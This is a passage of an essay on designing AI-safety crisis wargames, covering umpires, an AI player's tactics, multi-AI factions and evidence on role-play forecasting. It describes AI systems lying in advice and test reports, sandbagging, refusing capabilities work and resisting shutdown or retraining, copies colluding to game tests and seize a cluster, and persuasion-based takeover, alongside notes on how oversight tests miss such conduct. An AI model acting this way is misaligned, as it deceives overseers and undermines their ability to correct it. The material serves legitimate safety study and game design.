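No player could read everything an AI reads in a month, so the umpire has to summarise. If the summary has only one item, the player knows it matters, which the AI would have had to figure out for itself. The umpire can mix one important message with three or four dull ones and leave the player to work out which one matters. The umpire's judgement still affects the result, because the player can't respond to a message the umpire left out. If the umpire writes the first turn's summaries beforehand, someone else can at least check them.

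Another player can do part of this work. In *Watch the Skies!*, a megagame that *Thoughts on AI Safety Megagame Design* discusses as a model, one person runs the global news network and writes hourly briefs after interviewing other players. In a game with an AI player, similar briefs could be the AI's main source on events outside its company. They would contain mistakes, as real news does, and the AI player could try to influence them by giving the reporter an interview.

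### An opponent that everyone consults

The AI's opponents ask it for help in almost every turn, whereas an escort commander in a naval wargame doesn't ask the submarine where to search. They ask the AI to assess a treaty, write their software and check their security, because in the story it does these things better than anyone else. The person playing the AI has to help the other players while pursuing the AI's own aims.

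Advice therefore becomes a move, often one that takes little effort and carries little risk. A break-in requires an order to the umpire and leaves traces. Halden's estimate of the cost of inspections only required answering a question, and every figure in it was correct. If the estimate leads the chief executive to oppose the treaty, nobody can point to a hostile act. The AI's player can influence a decision by choosing which facts to mention first, how certain to sound, or which of two rivals gets the better answer.

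The player may know nothing about treaties or software, so the umpire has to supply the expertise. When the president asks whether China would comply with inspections, the umpire can hand the AI player a card that reads, "Your analysis: they probably would, for about a year." The player decides whether to pass this on, shorten it or contradict it. This gives the AI the knowledge the scenario requires and leaves its motives to the player.

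Research results can work the same way. If the company asks its AI to test a successor, the umpire privately gives the AI player the true finding, and the player writes the report that the company sees. The report might be complete, or it might arrive a turn late and leave out the awkward part. The safety chief needs a way to check it, such as having people repeat the test, which takes a turn, or comparing a few of the AI's answers with the umpire's cards.

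Even light checking is more likely than not to catch a lie over several turns. Suppose the AI player gives five answers per turn, one of them a lie, and the safety chief checks one at random. The chance of catching at least one lie is 20% in a single turn and 59% over four turns. The AI player therefore has a reason to save lies for decisions that matter and to be useful the rest of the time, which also earns the trust that makes its advice effective.

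Refusing to help is easier to notice. *AIs should also refuse to work on capabilities research* argues for refusal from the AI's point of view. An AI that builds a more capable system is creating its replacement, and it has little reason to expect that the replacement will share its values or that the company will keep the old model running. The comments on the essay include the stories of the AI that announced its sandbagging and the AI that stopped work until people it trusted were in charge. Both players used the company's dependence on their research as leverage.

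Commenters also said the company might try again until the AI cooperates, or train the refusal away. One expected an AI that wants to survive to foresee this and see open refusal as self-defeating. Another thought such training would be less reliable if the model could tell it apart from real work, since it might learn to comply only during training. A third worried that methods for stopping an AI from sandbagging would let an irresponsible developer override a justified refusal.

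A refusal may also be a sincere warning. One commenter asked what would happen if a company's automated safety researcher said that everyone had to slow down. The commenter doubted that the company would listen, because the best arguments might be hard for people to follow and the staff would want to carry on. The leadership might press for training that removed the objections. A human player running Lowmere faces the same temptation, with the added excuse that the AI in this kind of game is often lying.

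When the AI refuses a task, the umpire should treat the refusal as the start of a negotiation and ask the company to respond before the turn ends. If the company retrains the AI, it loses the AI's work for a turn, and the umpire gives the AI player a card with the result. The AI may now accept the task, or it may still object but have learned to keep quiet about it, and the company sees the same obedient behavior in either case.

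### The "Optimal China" session

The fullest account of gaining power by giving advice comes from a participant in the AI Futures Project's "Optimal China" exercise, who wrote it up the same day. Under the Chatham House Rule, the participant kept their own role and the other players' identities secret, so they may not have played the AI. The account is one person's summary of a long game, presented as a set of lessons with few details of individual turns.

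China's government found both the risk of human extinction and American dominance in AI unacceptable. The other players acted as they expected their characters to act in reality. China wanted a treaty to pause AI development but had little to offer the Americans, whose leaders and top AI company did not care enough about an AI takeover to give up their advantage.

In the participant's previous game, the US government had proposed the pause. China knew that the alternative was probably an American victory in the race, so almost any deal that gave it a share of the future was attractive. China made a counterproposal, but even economic partners such as Brazil were too afraid of opposing the Americans to support it. The balance of power between the two countries was therefore already causing difficulties for the human players in "Optimal China" before the AI had persuaded anyone.

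The ethical limits on the AI's pursuit of power helped it go undetected. American companies tested their models for misalignment, but they looked mainly for flagrant misconduct. This AI would not have committed any, so it could pass the tests without deception. The participant did not know of any good real-world tests for power-seeking or persuasion, and thought this was because suitable test environments are hard to build. A tester can easily check whether a model steals a password when it gets the chance, but testing whether it would slowly make itself indispensable to a government would take a long time and require something like a government.

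Umpires can build this weakness into a game. When the safety player asks whether the AI is safe, the umpire should ask what the test looks for and report only on that. "It did not sabotage the code we gave it" is a true answer that leaves most of the important questions unanswered. A safety player who wants to know about influence could ask who has changed their mind after consulting the AI.

In "Optimal China", everyone of strategic importance came to need AI advisers, and the AIs used any conflict between the humans to advance their own goals. An AI that advises two rivals can do this without making anything up, for instance by accurately telling each what the other is planning. The AIs could therefore take over by persuasion before they were superhuman.

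One of the AI's goals was to obey its specification, and the players used OpenAI's real one as a reference. To the extent that the AI wanted to follow it, principles such as human rights came first, followed by the system prompt, which is the standing instructions from whoever runs the model. When a power struggle broke out inside an American AI company, whichever side physically controlled the computers could write the system prompt and so direct the AI, within the limits of its principles. AIs with different system prompts also came into conflict with one another, which raises the question of how many AIs a single player should represent.

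The participant also noticed that an obedient AI could escape its limits without breaking a rule. Such an AI follows its specification and lets people correct it, so it looks safe, but it also advises the people who write the specification. If they gradually adopt its views, they will rewrite the specification to reflect its values, and the AI can then pursue those values by doing as it is told. The participant suggested that developers should perhaps err on the side of making AI systems easier to correct and, above all, avoid letting them exert undue influence on their users.

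The AI's victory depended largely on its persuasiveness, which the participant acknowledged real systems may not have. The humans still controlled the computers and the instructions for at least part of the game.

### Persuasion at the table

The AI player has to go through the umpire to break into a ministry, and the umpire may refuse or call for a dice roll. But the player can try to win over the president by talking directly to the person playing that role. If that person agrees, the AI has succeeded, and the umpire may not have heard the conversation.

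The person playing the president is probably easier to win over than a real president. Nobody's career is at stake, and nobody plays the lawyers, party colleagues and generals who would object. A bold agreement with the AI is also more interesting to play than another cautious turn. The player has a few minutes to decide on a subject they may not know well, and they have been told that the AI in the story understands it better than any human. Some of the AI's influence may come from the person playing the AI, who could be funny, senior or an old friend.

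Other features of a game make the AI less persuasive than a real system would be. The human players know that a person with secret goals is playing the AI, and many have come because they worry about AIs with secret goals. Real officials might have used an assistant every day for two years without a problem. The AI player can also hold only one conversation at a time and argues no better than other people, whereas a real system could talk to a minister's entire staff at once and remember every word. Overall, a game could make the AI either too persuasive or not persuasive enough, and the effect will differ from one group to the next.

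Designers partly decide how persuasive the AI is. *What happens when superhuman AIs compete for control*, a later scenario from the AI Futures Project, gives the AI's persuasive and manipulative abilities a larger role than *AI 2027* did and lists this among its changed assumptions. Game organisers can likewise tell players at the start how persuasive the AI is supposed to be.

The umpire then has to decide when a character would have resisted something that the player accepted. Overruling the player is risky, because people stop taking their decisions seriously when they see them cancelled. It is better to write some of the resistance into the briefs. A defence minister's brief might read, "You will never let software approve a strike, whatever anyone offers you. You sign nothing until the treasury has seen it." The player can then enjoy the AI's arguments and still turn it down.

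For large decisions, the umpire can ask who else would have to approve, and can delay the effect by a turn. If the president agrees to put Halden in charge of the power grid, the other players hear about it before it happens and have half an hour to object. The umpire can also object on behalf of institutions that have no player. For example, the grid's engineers might refuse to hand over control without a written order. The AI player may then have to persuade several people who want different things, as a real system would.

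A player who stubbornly rejects everything the AI says is harder to deal with, because an umpire can't order someone to feel convinced. But the umpire can change the character's circumstances. The minister may learn that her whole staff now drafts its recommendations with Halden, and that if she ignores them, she will lose a turn finding other advisers. She can still distrust the AI, but acting on that distrust will delay her, as it might delay a real minister.

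Organisers who want to reduce the effect of the player's charm can have the AI make its most important requests in writing. The umpire reads them aloud in the same flat voice as everyone else's messages, and the recipient answers without a conversation. In the debrief, the umpire can ask everyone who followed the AI's advice whether the argument, the AI's record of good advice or the person playing it convinced them.

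## One player for many AI systems

Halden's brief tells its player to regard every copy of Halden as itself, so one person can speak for all the copies that Lowmere runs. The brief doesn't cover the AIs of Lowmere's competitors, the systems that foreign governments use, or the successor in training. A real crisis might involve all of these systems, but a game usually has one or two people to play them.

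One player may have to decide what hundreds of thousands of AI copies do. The careers non-profit 80,000 Hours opened its October 2025 interview with Kokotajlo with a summary of *AI 2027*, in which the leading company runs 200,000 copies of one model in March 2027 and 300,000 copies of a better one, Agent-4, by that autumn. Each copy of Agent-4 works at 50 times human speed, so together they do as much work as 15 million copies at human speed.

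In the interview, Kokotajlo says that if one to five companies run a million copies of each of their best one to three models, "basically 10 minds" will decide almost everything. He counts each model as one mind because he assumes that all its copies have the same values.

Every role in a crisis game simplifies something. Adler's neighbour at the table spoke for the whole AI safety field, whose members disagree about a lot. The National Security Institute's *Playing the Adversary* (2026) expects an AI system that plays a country to show "unified national strategic intent", although real ministries quarrel. Having one player represent all the AI systems is riskier, because organisers often want to find out whether those systems would act together.

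### Ways to divide the AIs

The simplest arrangement is to have one person play every AI in the world. Two parallel sessions of an early version of Kokotajlo's exercise, at a conference in late 2024, each did this. It makes a coordinated AI takeover easy to see and requires only one brief and one private channel. But if the same person plays the American and the Chinese AI, the two can form a secret pact without sending a message that others could intercept, and neither can betray the other. The human players may conclude that AIs always collude, when the organisers built the collusion into the game by giving both AIs to one person.

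When one player controls all the AIs, a single roll also tends to set all their goals. The participant who played the head of OpenAI in one of the 2024 sessions thought it ended well only because the AIs' values, set by dice, were very good. If each AI has a one in three chance of being aligned, a single roll for all of them makes them all aligned in 33% of sessions and all misaligned in the rest. With separate rolls for three AIs, all three are aligned in only 4% of sessions and none is in 30%. In the other 67%, the humans face a mix of aligned and misaligned AIs and have to work out which are which.

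Giving each company or country its own AI player lets the game act out that problem. The AIs can bargain, inform on one another and break promises, and the president can ask one of them to check another's work. However, this setup hides any disagreement among copies of the same AI. It may also exaggerate national loyalty, since a player labeled "the Chinese AI" will probably side with China unless the brief gives a reason not to. People playing a game may also betray each other more readily than real AIs would. The umpire's work grows quickly as AI players are added, because the number of possible two-player secret partnerships rises from one with two players to ten with five.

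A stolen model, like the one in the AI Futures Project's exercise, is awkward to assign. If each country's AI systems have their own player, two people play copies of the same model. They need to know before play whether the copies started with the same goals and whether China has retrained its copy.

Organisers can also appoint a new player for each generation of AI. If one person plays both Halden and its successor, the successor is automatically loyal to Halden, and the hardest part of Halden's plan disappears. The AIs that declined to build successors worried that they couldn't control them. That worry is much easier to take seriously when somebody else will play the successor. The umpire could let Halden's player write three lines of the successor's brief, then roll dice in secret to see which lines survive training. This division shows whether an AI can pass on its goals, but it hides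 rivalry between companies. It also leaves the second player idle until the new model arrives, unless that person starts in a minor human role.

One player can voice several factions, as the AI player in "Optimal China" did. This needs no extra players and can represent a split that nobody expected at the start. But the player knows every faction's secrets, so no faction can bluff another, and betrayals happen only when the player decides they would make sense in the story. One remedy is to write each faction's orders on a separate card, using only what that faction knows. For an important negotiation, the umpire can have a second person speak for the other side for five minutes.

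### How many factions "Optimal China" needed

A commenter on the account of that session thought even several factions were too few. The commenter expected a future AI's goals to come mostly from its system prompt and the software around it, within limits set by the developer's specification. Two copies of one model with different instructions would then be different AIs, equally intelligent but with separate goals. On that view, the world would contain thousands or millions of AIs, and the commenter called a game with one to four a "pretty steep narrowing".

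One of the organisers replied that the game had thousands or millions of factions, but they were very unequal. The AIs in OpenAI's data centres all had essentially the same system prompt, perhaps with a few variants designed to work smoothly together. They made up 20% of the world's AIs at the start and slightly more than 50% at one point. The five largest factions held about 90% of the computing power, money and access to powerful people. The organiser therefore thought it reasonable to model one to four factions, plus many minor AIs that could cause trouble or raise warnings.

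These figures describe the imagined world of one session, as an organiser remembered it. They explain why the group played so few factions, but they are not evidence that real AIs will be as concentrated. A treaty or a good free model could spread computing power more widely, and the organisers would need to divide the AIs differently.

An AI's resources are also an imperfect guide to how much it matters. A small AI with access to one company's email could expose a plot by a much larger AI. Another reply to the commenter acknowledged something similar, saying that the public's AIs did little to change the outcome of the session but might have done so if there had been a pause. An umpire can represent the minor AIs by rolling one die per turn. On a 6, one of them leaks a secret or causes an accident. Over eight turns, the chance of at least one such event is 77%.

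### Whether copies share goals

The organiser accepted the commenter's premise that goals come from instructions, but argued that there would be a few factions rather than millions because resources were concentrated. That argument holds only if copies with the same instructions also have the same goals. If a tenth of OpenAI's AIs had broken away when OpenAI had half of the world's AIs, the rebels would have been 5% of all AIs. If every AI had equal resources, the rebels would have had half as much as all the minor factions combined.

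Identical instructions can produce conflicting goals. If every copy of an AI wants Lowmere to win, the copies can work together, but if each wants to keep itself running, they compete for computers and none gains from another's success. *How to Count AIs* (2026), a paper on legal liability for AI agents, calls goals of the second kind indexical because they refer to whichever copy holds them. The paper also points out that an agent with coherent goals may consist of more than a model's weights, such as a shared memory or a group of smaller agents.

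The evidence on how models regard their copies is mixed. *How to Count AIs* describes tests by Palisade Research in which OpenAI's o3 sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 initial runs. In a variation, the prompt told the model that the computer held its only copy, and the paper takes the results as a sign that some models care about their copies. *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models* (2026) reports experiments that trained models to hold different ideas of what they are. Models that learned to identify with their weights rejected deleting those weights in 56% to 87% of responses, but rejected a change aimed at the running instance in at most 28%. A model that identifies with its weights might therefore readily sacrifice a copy. But training produced this attitude, so different training could produce a model that puts its own copy first.

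Copies of a model can also come to behave differently during use. *Where is the Mind?* (2026), a philosophical paper on how to count the minds in a language model, notes that a model behaves differently in different conversations and can seem to acquire a new character when someone jailbreaks it. The paper attributes stable values to personas, the consistent characters a model can adopt. If that is right, a company's copies form one faction only while they keep the same persona.

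An incident at OpenAI in July 2026 is the best evidence for the organiser's side. The company had given tens of thousands of copies of a model separate hacking tests, many of which were impossible. Some copies found that they could leave messages for one another in a shared software store. According to investigators from the research groups METR and Redwood Research, about 1,200 copies exchanged more than 70,000 messages. Roughly 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data, to try to learn how the tests were scored. A few gave up their own chance of passing so that the others could learn what the scoring program checked. The investigators found no copy that tried to alert a human.

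These copies had separate tasks but behaved as one faction. However, OpenAI had trained the model to collaborate with other agents, and most of the copies it launched never joined. Those that did had found a way to communicate, and many of them faced the same impossible test. A newer and more capable model later found the abandoned messages and carried on, eventually taking over a research cluster at OpenAI. At least in this case, the newer model didn't need a pact with its predecessor to continue its work.

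This suggests letting one player command all the AI's copies for as long as they can communicate with each other. If the safety chief cuts the connection between two data centres, the AI player should have to write standing orders for the isolated copies, and the umpire should decide how those copies apply them. The human players can then divide the AI regardless of anyone's theory of what its copies are.

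### What rival AIs add to a story

The AI Futures Project explored a world of several powerful AIs in *What happens when superhuman AIs compete for control*. This is a written scenario rather than a game, so its author chose every move. It changes two main assumptions of *AI 2027*. In the new scenario, the leading company, OpenBrain, has two American competitors only a month behind, and OpenBrain's misaligned Agent-4 resists being shut down.

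Agent-4 expects its makers to discover its disloyalty, so it quietly lets Chinese hackers steal its weights. The Chinese company that receives them tells its own AI, Deep-1, to study Agent-4. Deep-1 is also misaligned, and it decides to cooperate. Each AI would like to work with the other while that is useful and then seize power alone, so they mix hundreds of thousands of copies of both systems throughout the company's work to ensure that each depends on the other.

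In the United States, the president orders Agent-4 and Elara-3, a competitor's AI, to test each other for misalignment. Elara-3 is aligned and correctly concludes that Agent-4 is not. But Agent-4 has altered its own records and draws attention to everything suspicious in Elara-3's records, so the scientists can't be sure which AI to believe. The White House shuts Agent-4 down anyway. By then it has hidden copies of itself elsewhere, and it soon offers its services to dozens of governments that fear American dominance.

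A single AI player would find these scenes hard to perform. In the mutual test, that person would have to argue both sides while knowing which one was lying. With two players, the aligned AI's player has to persuade the president with honest evidence, while the misaligned AI's player can ruin a truthful witness's reputation. The scenario's author thinks an aligned AI benefits because true accounts are more consistent than false ones, while a misaligned AI benefits because it can act without asking permission or obeying the law. Two players could find out which advantage matters more with a particular group of officials, though a player's persuasiveness might matter more than either.

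At the end of the story, Agent-4 and the improved Chinese AI, now called Deep-2, estimate that they have only a 10% chance of taking over, so they offer to leave Earth alone in return for three-quarters of the rest of the universe. Elara-3 accepts on behalf of the United States and its allies, and tells the White House. The other two hide the deal from their host governments. All three then design a new AI to enforce the deal, because none trusts the others to keep to it once they are strong enough to break it.

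Kokotajlo commented that the upheaval followed by a grand treaty felt a bit too fast and too optimistic, but that similar things happen quite often in the project's exercises. He also admitted that before he read the scenario, he hadn't carefully considered how two misaligned AIs might cooperate in these circumstances, even though the project had already run many exercises. One reason may be that a single player controls all the AIs and so never has to ask whether the other AI can be trusted.

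The author thought a collapse of the deal into world war was equally plausible, but let the deal hold partly because that version was easier to work out. In a game with separate AI players, the person playing Deep-2 would decide whether to keep the deal without knowing what Agent-4's player had written on the order sheet.

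## Whether people can portray a non-human strategist

If Deep-2 has its own player, that person decides whether it keeps its promises, and may be a poor guide to what an AI would do. The AI may be cleverer than its player, and it may want things that no person wants. It may also think in an unfamiliar way, without fatigue or fear, in many copies at once, and with patchy memory of its earlier tasks. These difficulties need different remedies. For example, a chess grandmaster might plan better than most people who play the AI, but would be no better at adopting a machine's goals.

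### An AI cleverer than its player

Adler doubted that his plans were as good as a superintelligence's, and anyone playing an AI could have the same doubt. But a weak plan is still informative if it works. Suppose Halden's player gets a copy of the AI out of Lowmere by persuading a busy engineer to skip a check. If the engineer and the safety chief behaved believably, an ordinary person has found a weakness in the company's defences in half an hour. A cleverer AI with the same access could exploit that weakness or find a better one.

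A failed plan shows much less, because the defences have stopped only one idea from one person. Repeating the game gives limited reassurance. Even if one player in seven could find a way out, there is about a 5% chance that twenty players in a row would miss it. Twenty failures are also weak evidence about an AI that plans better than any of those players. Lowmere can therefore use the game to find vulnerabilities, but not to establish that it is safe.

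A success counts as evidence only if the umpire had a good reason to allow it. If the umpire let the copy escape because Halden is meant to be brilliant, the result reflects the umpire's beliefs about brilliant AIs. For each success, the umpire should note whether the player described a convincing method or whether the umpire allowed it on the basis of capability level alone, since Lowmere can work out what to fix only from a described method.

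The umpire can still let the AI succeed at a single feat, such as a break-in, without the player explaining how the AI did it. Good strategy is harder to grant because it consists of choosing the right feat at the right time. The umpire can imitate it by letting the AI player write two alternative orders, reading everyone else's secret orders, and then carrying out whichever alternative serves the AI better. Suppose Halden's player writes "move the backups" and "delete the access logs", and the safety chief has ordered a search of the backup servers. The umpire moves the backups, and Halden seems to have foreseen the search, though nobody at the table can explain how. The umpire should allow this only against people whose habits the AI has had a chance to study, since even a superb strategist can't predict what a stranger will do on a whim.

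### The AI-box experiments

In 2002, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who warned that advanced AI could be dangerous, played an AI in two early tests. He was answering people who thought a powerful AI would be safe if it were sealed in a computer and could only exchange text with its makers. They believed they could always refuse to let it out. Yudkowsky offered to play the AI in a private online chat with a gatekeeper who could release it. They would talk for at least two hours, and Yudkowsky would pay the gatekeeper if he failed to persuade them to let the AI out.

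Nathan Russell played the gatekeeper in March for $10, and David McFadzean did so in July for $20. Both let the AI out. Yudkowsky told a mailing list in July that the second conversation had taken about four hours. He later said he had played three more games for higher stakes, winning the first and losing the other two.

After the second test, Yudkowsky wrote a protocol for future ones. The AI player may not offer the gatekeeper real money, and tricking the gatekeeper into typing the release message doesn't count as a release. The gatekeeper may refuse to release the AI for any reason or none, but must keep talking until the agreed time is up. If the gatekeeper demands a cure for cancer, the AI player can say the AI has produced one, and both players must treat it as real. The player can therefore pretend to have the AI's scientific ability, but has to persuade the gatekeeper using their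 own.

Nobody outside the games knows what persuaded the gatekeepers. The protocol forbids either party from revealing anything but the outcome unless both agree. When someone on the mailing list asked to see the conversations, Yudkowsky replied that they were "still secret", because readers would tell themselves that the same arguments wouldn't have worked on them. The secrecy also means nobody can check whether the arguments would work outside a game. Yudkowsky calls the results "strictly anecdotal evidence". The two releases in 2002 suggest that a person playing the AI can sometimes talk their way out, and his later losses don't show that a cleverer AI would fail.

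### Goals that no person has

A player whose brief doesn't cover a situation will probably ask, "What would I do?" This leads to mirror-imaging. In *Role Playing*, the forecasting researcher J. Scott Armstrong (2001) cites evidence that people in a conflict often assume others will respond as they would. He thinks experts are especially likely to lack perspective when they are party to the conflict. One of his examples is the food company Nestlé, which did not seem to understand the people protesting its sale of infant formula in poor countries.

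A person playing an AI can mistakenly give it human reactions in small ways. A player who has been lied to may want revenge, although the brief doesn't describe the AI as minding lies. Another may treat the deletion of one copy of the AI as a death and fight it, or apologise when caught because people usually do.

A player who tries not to behave like a person may copy a film villain instead. Designers of military games can make a similar mistake with human enemies. According to *It Is Time to Democratize Wargaming Using Generative AI*, an opinion piece from the Washington think tank CSIS, research teams spend hours choosing the "scariest approximations of opposing forces". The piece also says that consultants often play the enemy because Chinese and Russian citizens with government connections are hard to recruit. It does not study how well the consultants do. Its three contributors, one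 of whom works for Scale AI, want language models to take over such roles.

A convincing portrayal of a rival doesn't help if the organisers reject it. Green (2002), in *Forecasting decisions in conflict situations*, describes how executives at Contact Energy, a New Zealand electricity company, played the managers of competing generators before a reform of the market. They ignored the behaviour they saw in the role-play because it contradicted their beliefs about how the market would work. One of the company's managers later said the exercise had correctly foretold the future, "to our cost". This is one manager's recollection, but it is a good reason not to dismiss an AI player's move just because it seems odd.

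The best remedy for mirror-imaging is a brief that gives players a definite rule to follow instead of letting them ask "What would I do?" People can follow such a rule even when it conflicts with their own values. In one of Armstrong's experiments, groups of seven played the board of the drug company Upjohn after medical scientists had unanimously recommended withdrawing its drug Panalba. Only 2% of 71 people answering as themselves would have kept selling the drug and fought a ban, but 76% of the 83 role-playing groups did so, as the real company had, and none withdrew the drug. However, profit and loyalty to a firm are familiar motives, and an AI's goal might resemble nothing the player has ever wanted.

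Armstrong cites a study in which people told to act as they themselves would in a role behaved quite differently from people told to act as they thought the character would. He found no good evidence on which instruction gives better forecasts, so he recommends running some sessions with each and trusting the results less if they differ. For an AI role, the first instruction encourages mirror-imaging, while the second encourages players to act out their own theories of AI.

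Avin and colleagues suggested that in their role-plays, about one in ten of a player's actions should be something the player thinks the character has only a 10% chance of doing. This rule of thumb could help someone playing an AI, because they would occasionally have to look past the obvious human response.

Organisers can also test for mirror-imaging directly. They give two players the same goals and powers, but tell one that the character is Halden, the AI, and the other that it is Lowmere's ambitious deputy head. If the two make much the same moves over several sessions, the AI's player has probably been playing an ambitious human.

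### How well role-play predicts human decisions

The best evidence that people can stand in for others comes from studies of human conflicts by Armstrong and Kesten Green, another forecasting researcher. They took real disputes, disguised the names, and had people act them out. Each role-player read descriptions of their own role and then of the dispute. The role-players negotiated until they reached a decision or ran out of time, then matched the result to a list of possible decisions. Other people read the same material and chose the decision they thought most likely.

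One dispute was a nurses' strike over pay. In each of 22 groups, two people played managers, two played union negotiators and one played a mediator. The two sides had to call in the mediator if they hadn't agreed within thirty minutes. Eighteen groups reached the same settlement as the real parties.

Green's 2002 study covered six conflicts. Role-plays with 933 participants produced the real decision 64% of the time. Experts in game theory, the mathematical study of strategic choice, were right 37% of the time, and people using only their own judgement were right 28% of the time. For *Game theory, simulated interaction, and unaided judgement for forecasting decisions in conflicts* (2005), Green dropped the Panalba case, in which the opposing sides never met, and added three new conflicts. The table shows the percentage of correct forecasts for each conflict.

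| Conflict | Guessing | Students' judgement | Game theorists | Role-play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch artists occupy a museum to demand state support | 17 | 5 | 6 | 29 |
| American football players demand a share of revenue | 25 | 13 | 29 | 60 |
| Manufacturer wants to sell appliances through supermarkets | 33 | 15 | 23 | 75 |
| Telephone company tries to take over a smaller one | 25 | 29 | 0 | 40 |
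| Managers disagree about an investment | 33 | 35 | 22 | 59 |
| Employee disputes her pay grade | 25 | 35 | 43 | 60 |
| Iraq and Syria quarrel over the Euphrates | 33 | 51 | 75 | 90 |
| Nurses strike over pay | 33 | 64 | 50 | 82 |
| Average | 28 | 31 | 31 | 62 |

The role-players were nearly all students without special knowledge of the disputes. Green had asked 77 people with an interest in conflicts how accurate they expected each method to be. Their median answers were 50% for game theorists and 40% for role-play by novices, but role-play turned out to be more accurate. It was still wrong more often than right in two of the eight conflicts. Combining the role-plays of each conflict into a single forecast gave the right answer for seven of the eight.

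The advantage seems to come from acting out the conflict with other people. Green and Armstrong (2009), in *Role thinking*, found that only imagining oneself in each party's position helps little. Using this method, 27 postgraduate students at a naval college, whom the researchers counted as experts, predicted the decision correctly 31% of the time, and 103 other students did so 33% of the time. Guessing would have scored 28%, while groups that acted out the roles scored 60%.

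Erev, Roth, Slonim and Barron, and separately Goodwin, questioned these results, suggesting that game theory might suit some kinds of conflict better than others. Green chose the three new conflicts for the 2005 study partly to meet that objection. The game theorists did better on these than on the earlier conflicts, with 39% correct, compared with 63% for role-play.

*Assessing game theory, role playing, and unaided judgment* (Armstrong, 2002) discusses further criticisms of the six-conflict study. Some reviewers thought it had too few participants, and one complained that groups had different amounts of time. With so few conflicts, the choice of cases might also have favoured role-play. Armstrong replied that role-play had reduced errors by about as much in the three easiest cases as in the three hardest. He acknowledged that researchers who expect a result may unintentionally help to produce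 it, and suggested that a supporter of game theory repeat the work. In *Embroiled in a conflict*, Green (2002) also answered his critics and stood by his conclusion.

Armstrong was not a neutral judge, because four of the six conflicts came from his own research and he had told Green in advance that the journal would accept the paper if Green dealt reasonably with the reviewers' concerns. The methods compared also took unequal effort, since ten students might spend an hour acting out the investment dispute while one person predicted its outcome in fifteen minutes. The differences are large enough to take seriously, but the evidence comes from a few conflicts and two researchers who worked closely together.

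### Why this success may not carry over to an AI

Armstrong advises organisers to choose players who are "somewhat similar" to the people they represent, though he found little sign that close similarity matters. When groups acted out the investment dispute, Green gave the leading roles in eight of them to natural leaders and people good with numbers, and assigned roles randomly in nine others. Five groups of each kind reached the real decision. This is reassuring for a student who has to play a minister, but both know what it is like to lose face, resent an unfair offer or want a meeting to end, and an AI might share none of these experiences. New Zealand students could stand in for Iraqi and Syrian officials because they had such experiences in common.

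Acting out a situation can predict human behaviour better than thinking about it. In Stanley Milgram's obedience experiment, 65% of subjects obeyed every order to give another person what they believed were electric shocks. Psychology students had predicted that 1% would. Armstrong describes a re-enactment in which 80% of the 30 role-players obeyed fully, which was too high but much closer. The role-players presumably felt some of the same pressure from authority as the original subjects, but a person playing an AI can't count on feeling whatever would motivate the AI.

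Green could also score his role-plays against the outcome of the real nurses' dispute, which had already been settled. Nobody can yet score a portrayal of a superintelligence, so a person who consistently plays the AI wrongly may never find out.

Crisis games also have more parties than the conflicts in these studies, and Armstrong expects role-play to work best with two. His example with many more than two is the mock party convention that Washington and Lee University held before US presidential elections, in which students represented many states and interest groups. Up to 1984, it picked the actual nominee 13 times out of 18. For the 12 elections that also had opinion polls, the convention and the polls were each right eight times.

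Much of the AI player's work is solitary planning, where role-play may lose its advantage. In Green's 2002 study, game theorists beat the role-players only on Panalba, the case in which the opposing sides did not meet.

The studies are more encouraging about how well role-play represents the humans in the game. A president who receives an offer from an AI is still a person surrounded by other people, and role-play may predict well how such a group responds to an offer, a threat or a helpful lie. A game can therefore reveal something about the officials even if the person playing the AI portrays it inaccurately, provided that the player puts them under the kind of pressure a real AI might apply.

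### Thinking in an unfamiliar way

A player can't decide to think like a machine, but the umpire can impose some of the conditions a machine works under. This is the best way to handle the AI's unfamiliar way of thinking, and it relies less on the player's acting.

Fatigue is the easiest problem to deal with. Two people can alternate turns as the AI, or one player can write orders for the later turns before getting tired.

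Players are in no real danger, which can make a fearless AI seem easier to portray, but having nothing to lose may also lead them to gamble wildly, especially in the last turn. The umpire can keep the AI player from knowing which turn is the last. The brief can also set a numerical risk limit instead of relying on the player's courage, for instance "Act only if you think the chance of discovery is below one in ten." The player may still fear looking foolish or annoying a friend, which would make the AI more timid than it should be.

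Many copies can act on standing orders, for example if the safety chief has cut the connection between two data centres. Imperfect memory is harder to portray, because a person remembers the previous turn whether or not the AI would. The organisers can bring in a new player for each task and give them only one index card of notes from the last player. If the card reads "Don't trust the safety chief" without a reason, the new player has to guess why. The AI's plan then depends on written notes, which the human players might find. The copies at OpenAI that left messages in a shared software store depended on notes in much the same way.

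These rules reproduce an AI's circumstances, but the person holding the index card still reasons like a forgetful human. Designers also can't write rules for differences they don't know about. Few would have thought to have an AI insist that a real network was a simulation before Claude Mythos 5 did so. Reports of such incidents are a good source of new rules, at least for AIs similar to today's.

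### Help for the AI player

The simplest aid is to have a team play the AI. Suppose each person has a 5% chance of thinking of a plan that would defeat the humans. If three people think independently, the chance that at least one finds such a plan is 14%. They should write down their ideas separately before discussing them, or the first suggestion will shape the rest. Armstrong reports that most role-play research used two people for each party, and thinks that using more than one may strengthen the role and encourage improvisation.

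Using a team helps less with portraying the AI's goals, because its members are all human. If three people agree that "anyone" would resist a shutdown, they may become more confident in their shared assumption that the AI thinks as they do. The team can assign one member to ask which line of the brief supports each move.

More time also helps mainly with cleverness. An AI that thinks 50 times faster than a person gets 25 hours' worth of thinking out of a half-hour turn. Organisers can't fit that much human thinking into a turn, but they could give the AI player the scenario a week early to prepare for the humans' most likely moves. In a game with one turn per day, the AI player could work on the plan overnight. More time did not improve the game theorists' forecasts in Green's 2005 study. Those who spent less than 40 minutes on a forecast were right 34% of the time, and those who spent longer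 were right 30% of the time. But they were predicting other people's decisions, and an extra hour is probably more useful for planning one's own.

Giving the player more information lets them exploit opportunities that a real AI would notice, such as a gap in the company's security. However, the umpire who summarises that information does some of the AI's thinking.

Technical advisers can explain whether a system could copy itself overnight and how a company would detect it. Avin and colleagues found that many players had some idea of what a US president can do but knew much less about the heads of technology companies and AI laboratories, so players in human roles need this help too. One adviser can answer technical questions for everyone, so that whoever plays the president doesn't lose just because they don't know what model weights are.

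Advisers have less authority on what the AI would decide. Green's *Value of expertise for forecasting decisions in conflicts* compared 106 forecasts by experts with 169 by novices for eight real conflicts. The experts did little better than the novices, neither group did much better than guessing, and experts with more experience were no more accurate than those with less. Those conflicts were between people, and experts have much more evidence about people than an engineer has about what a superintelligence would want, however sure the engineer is.

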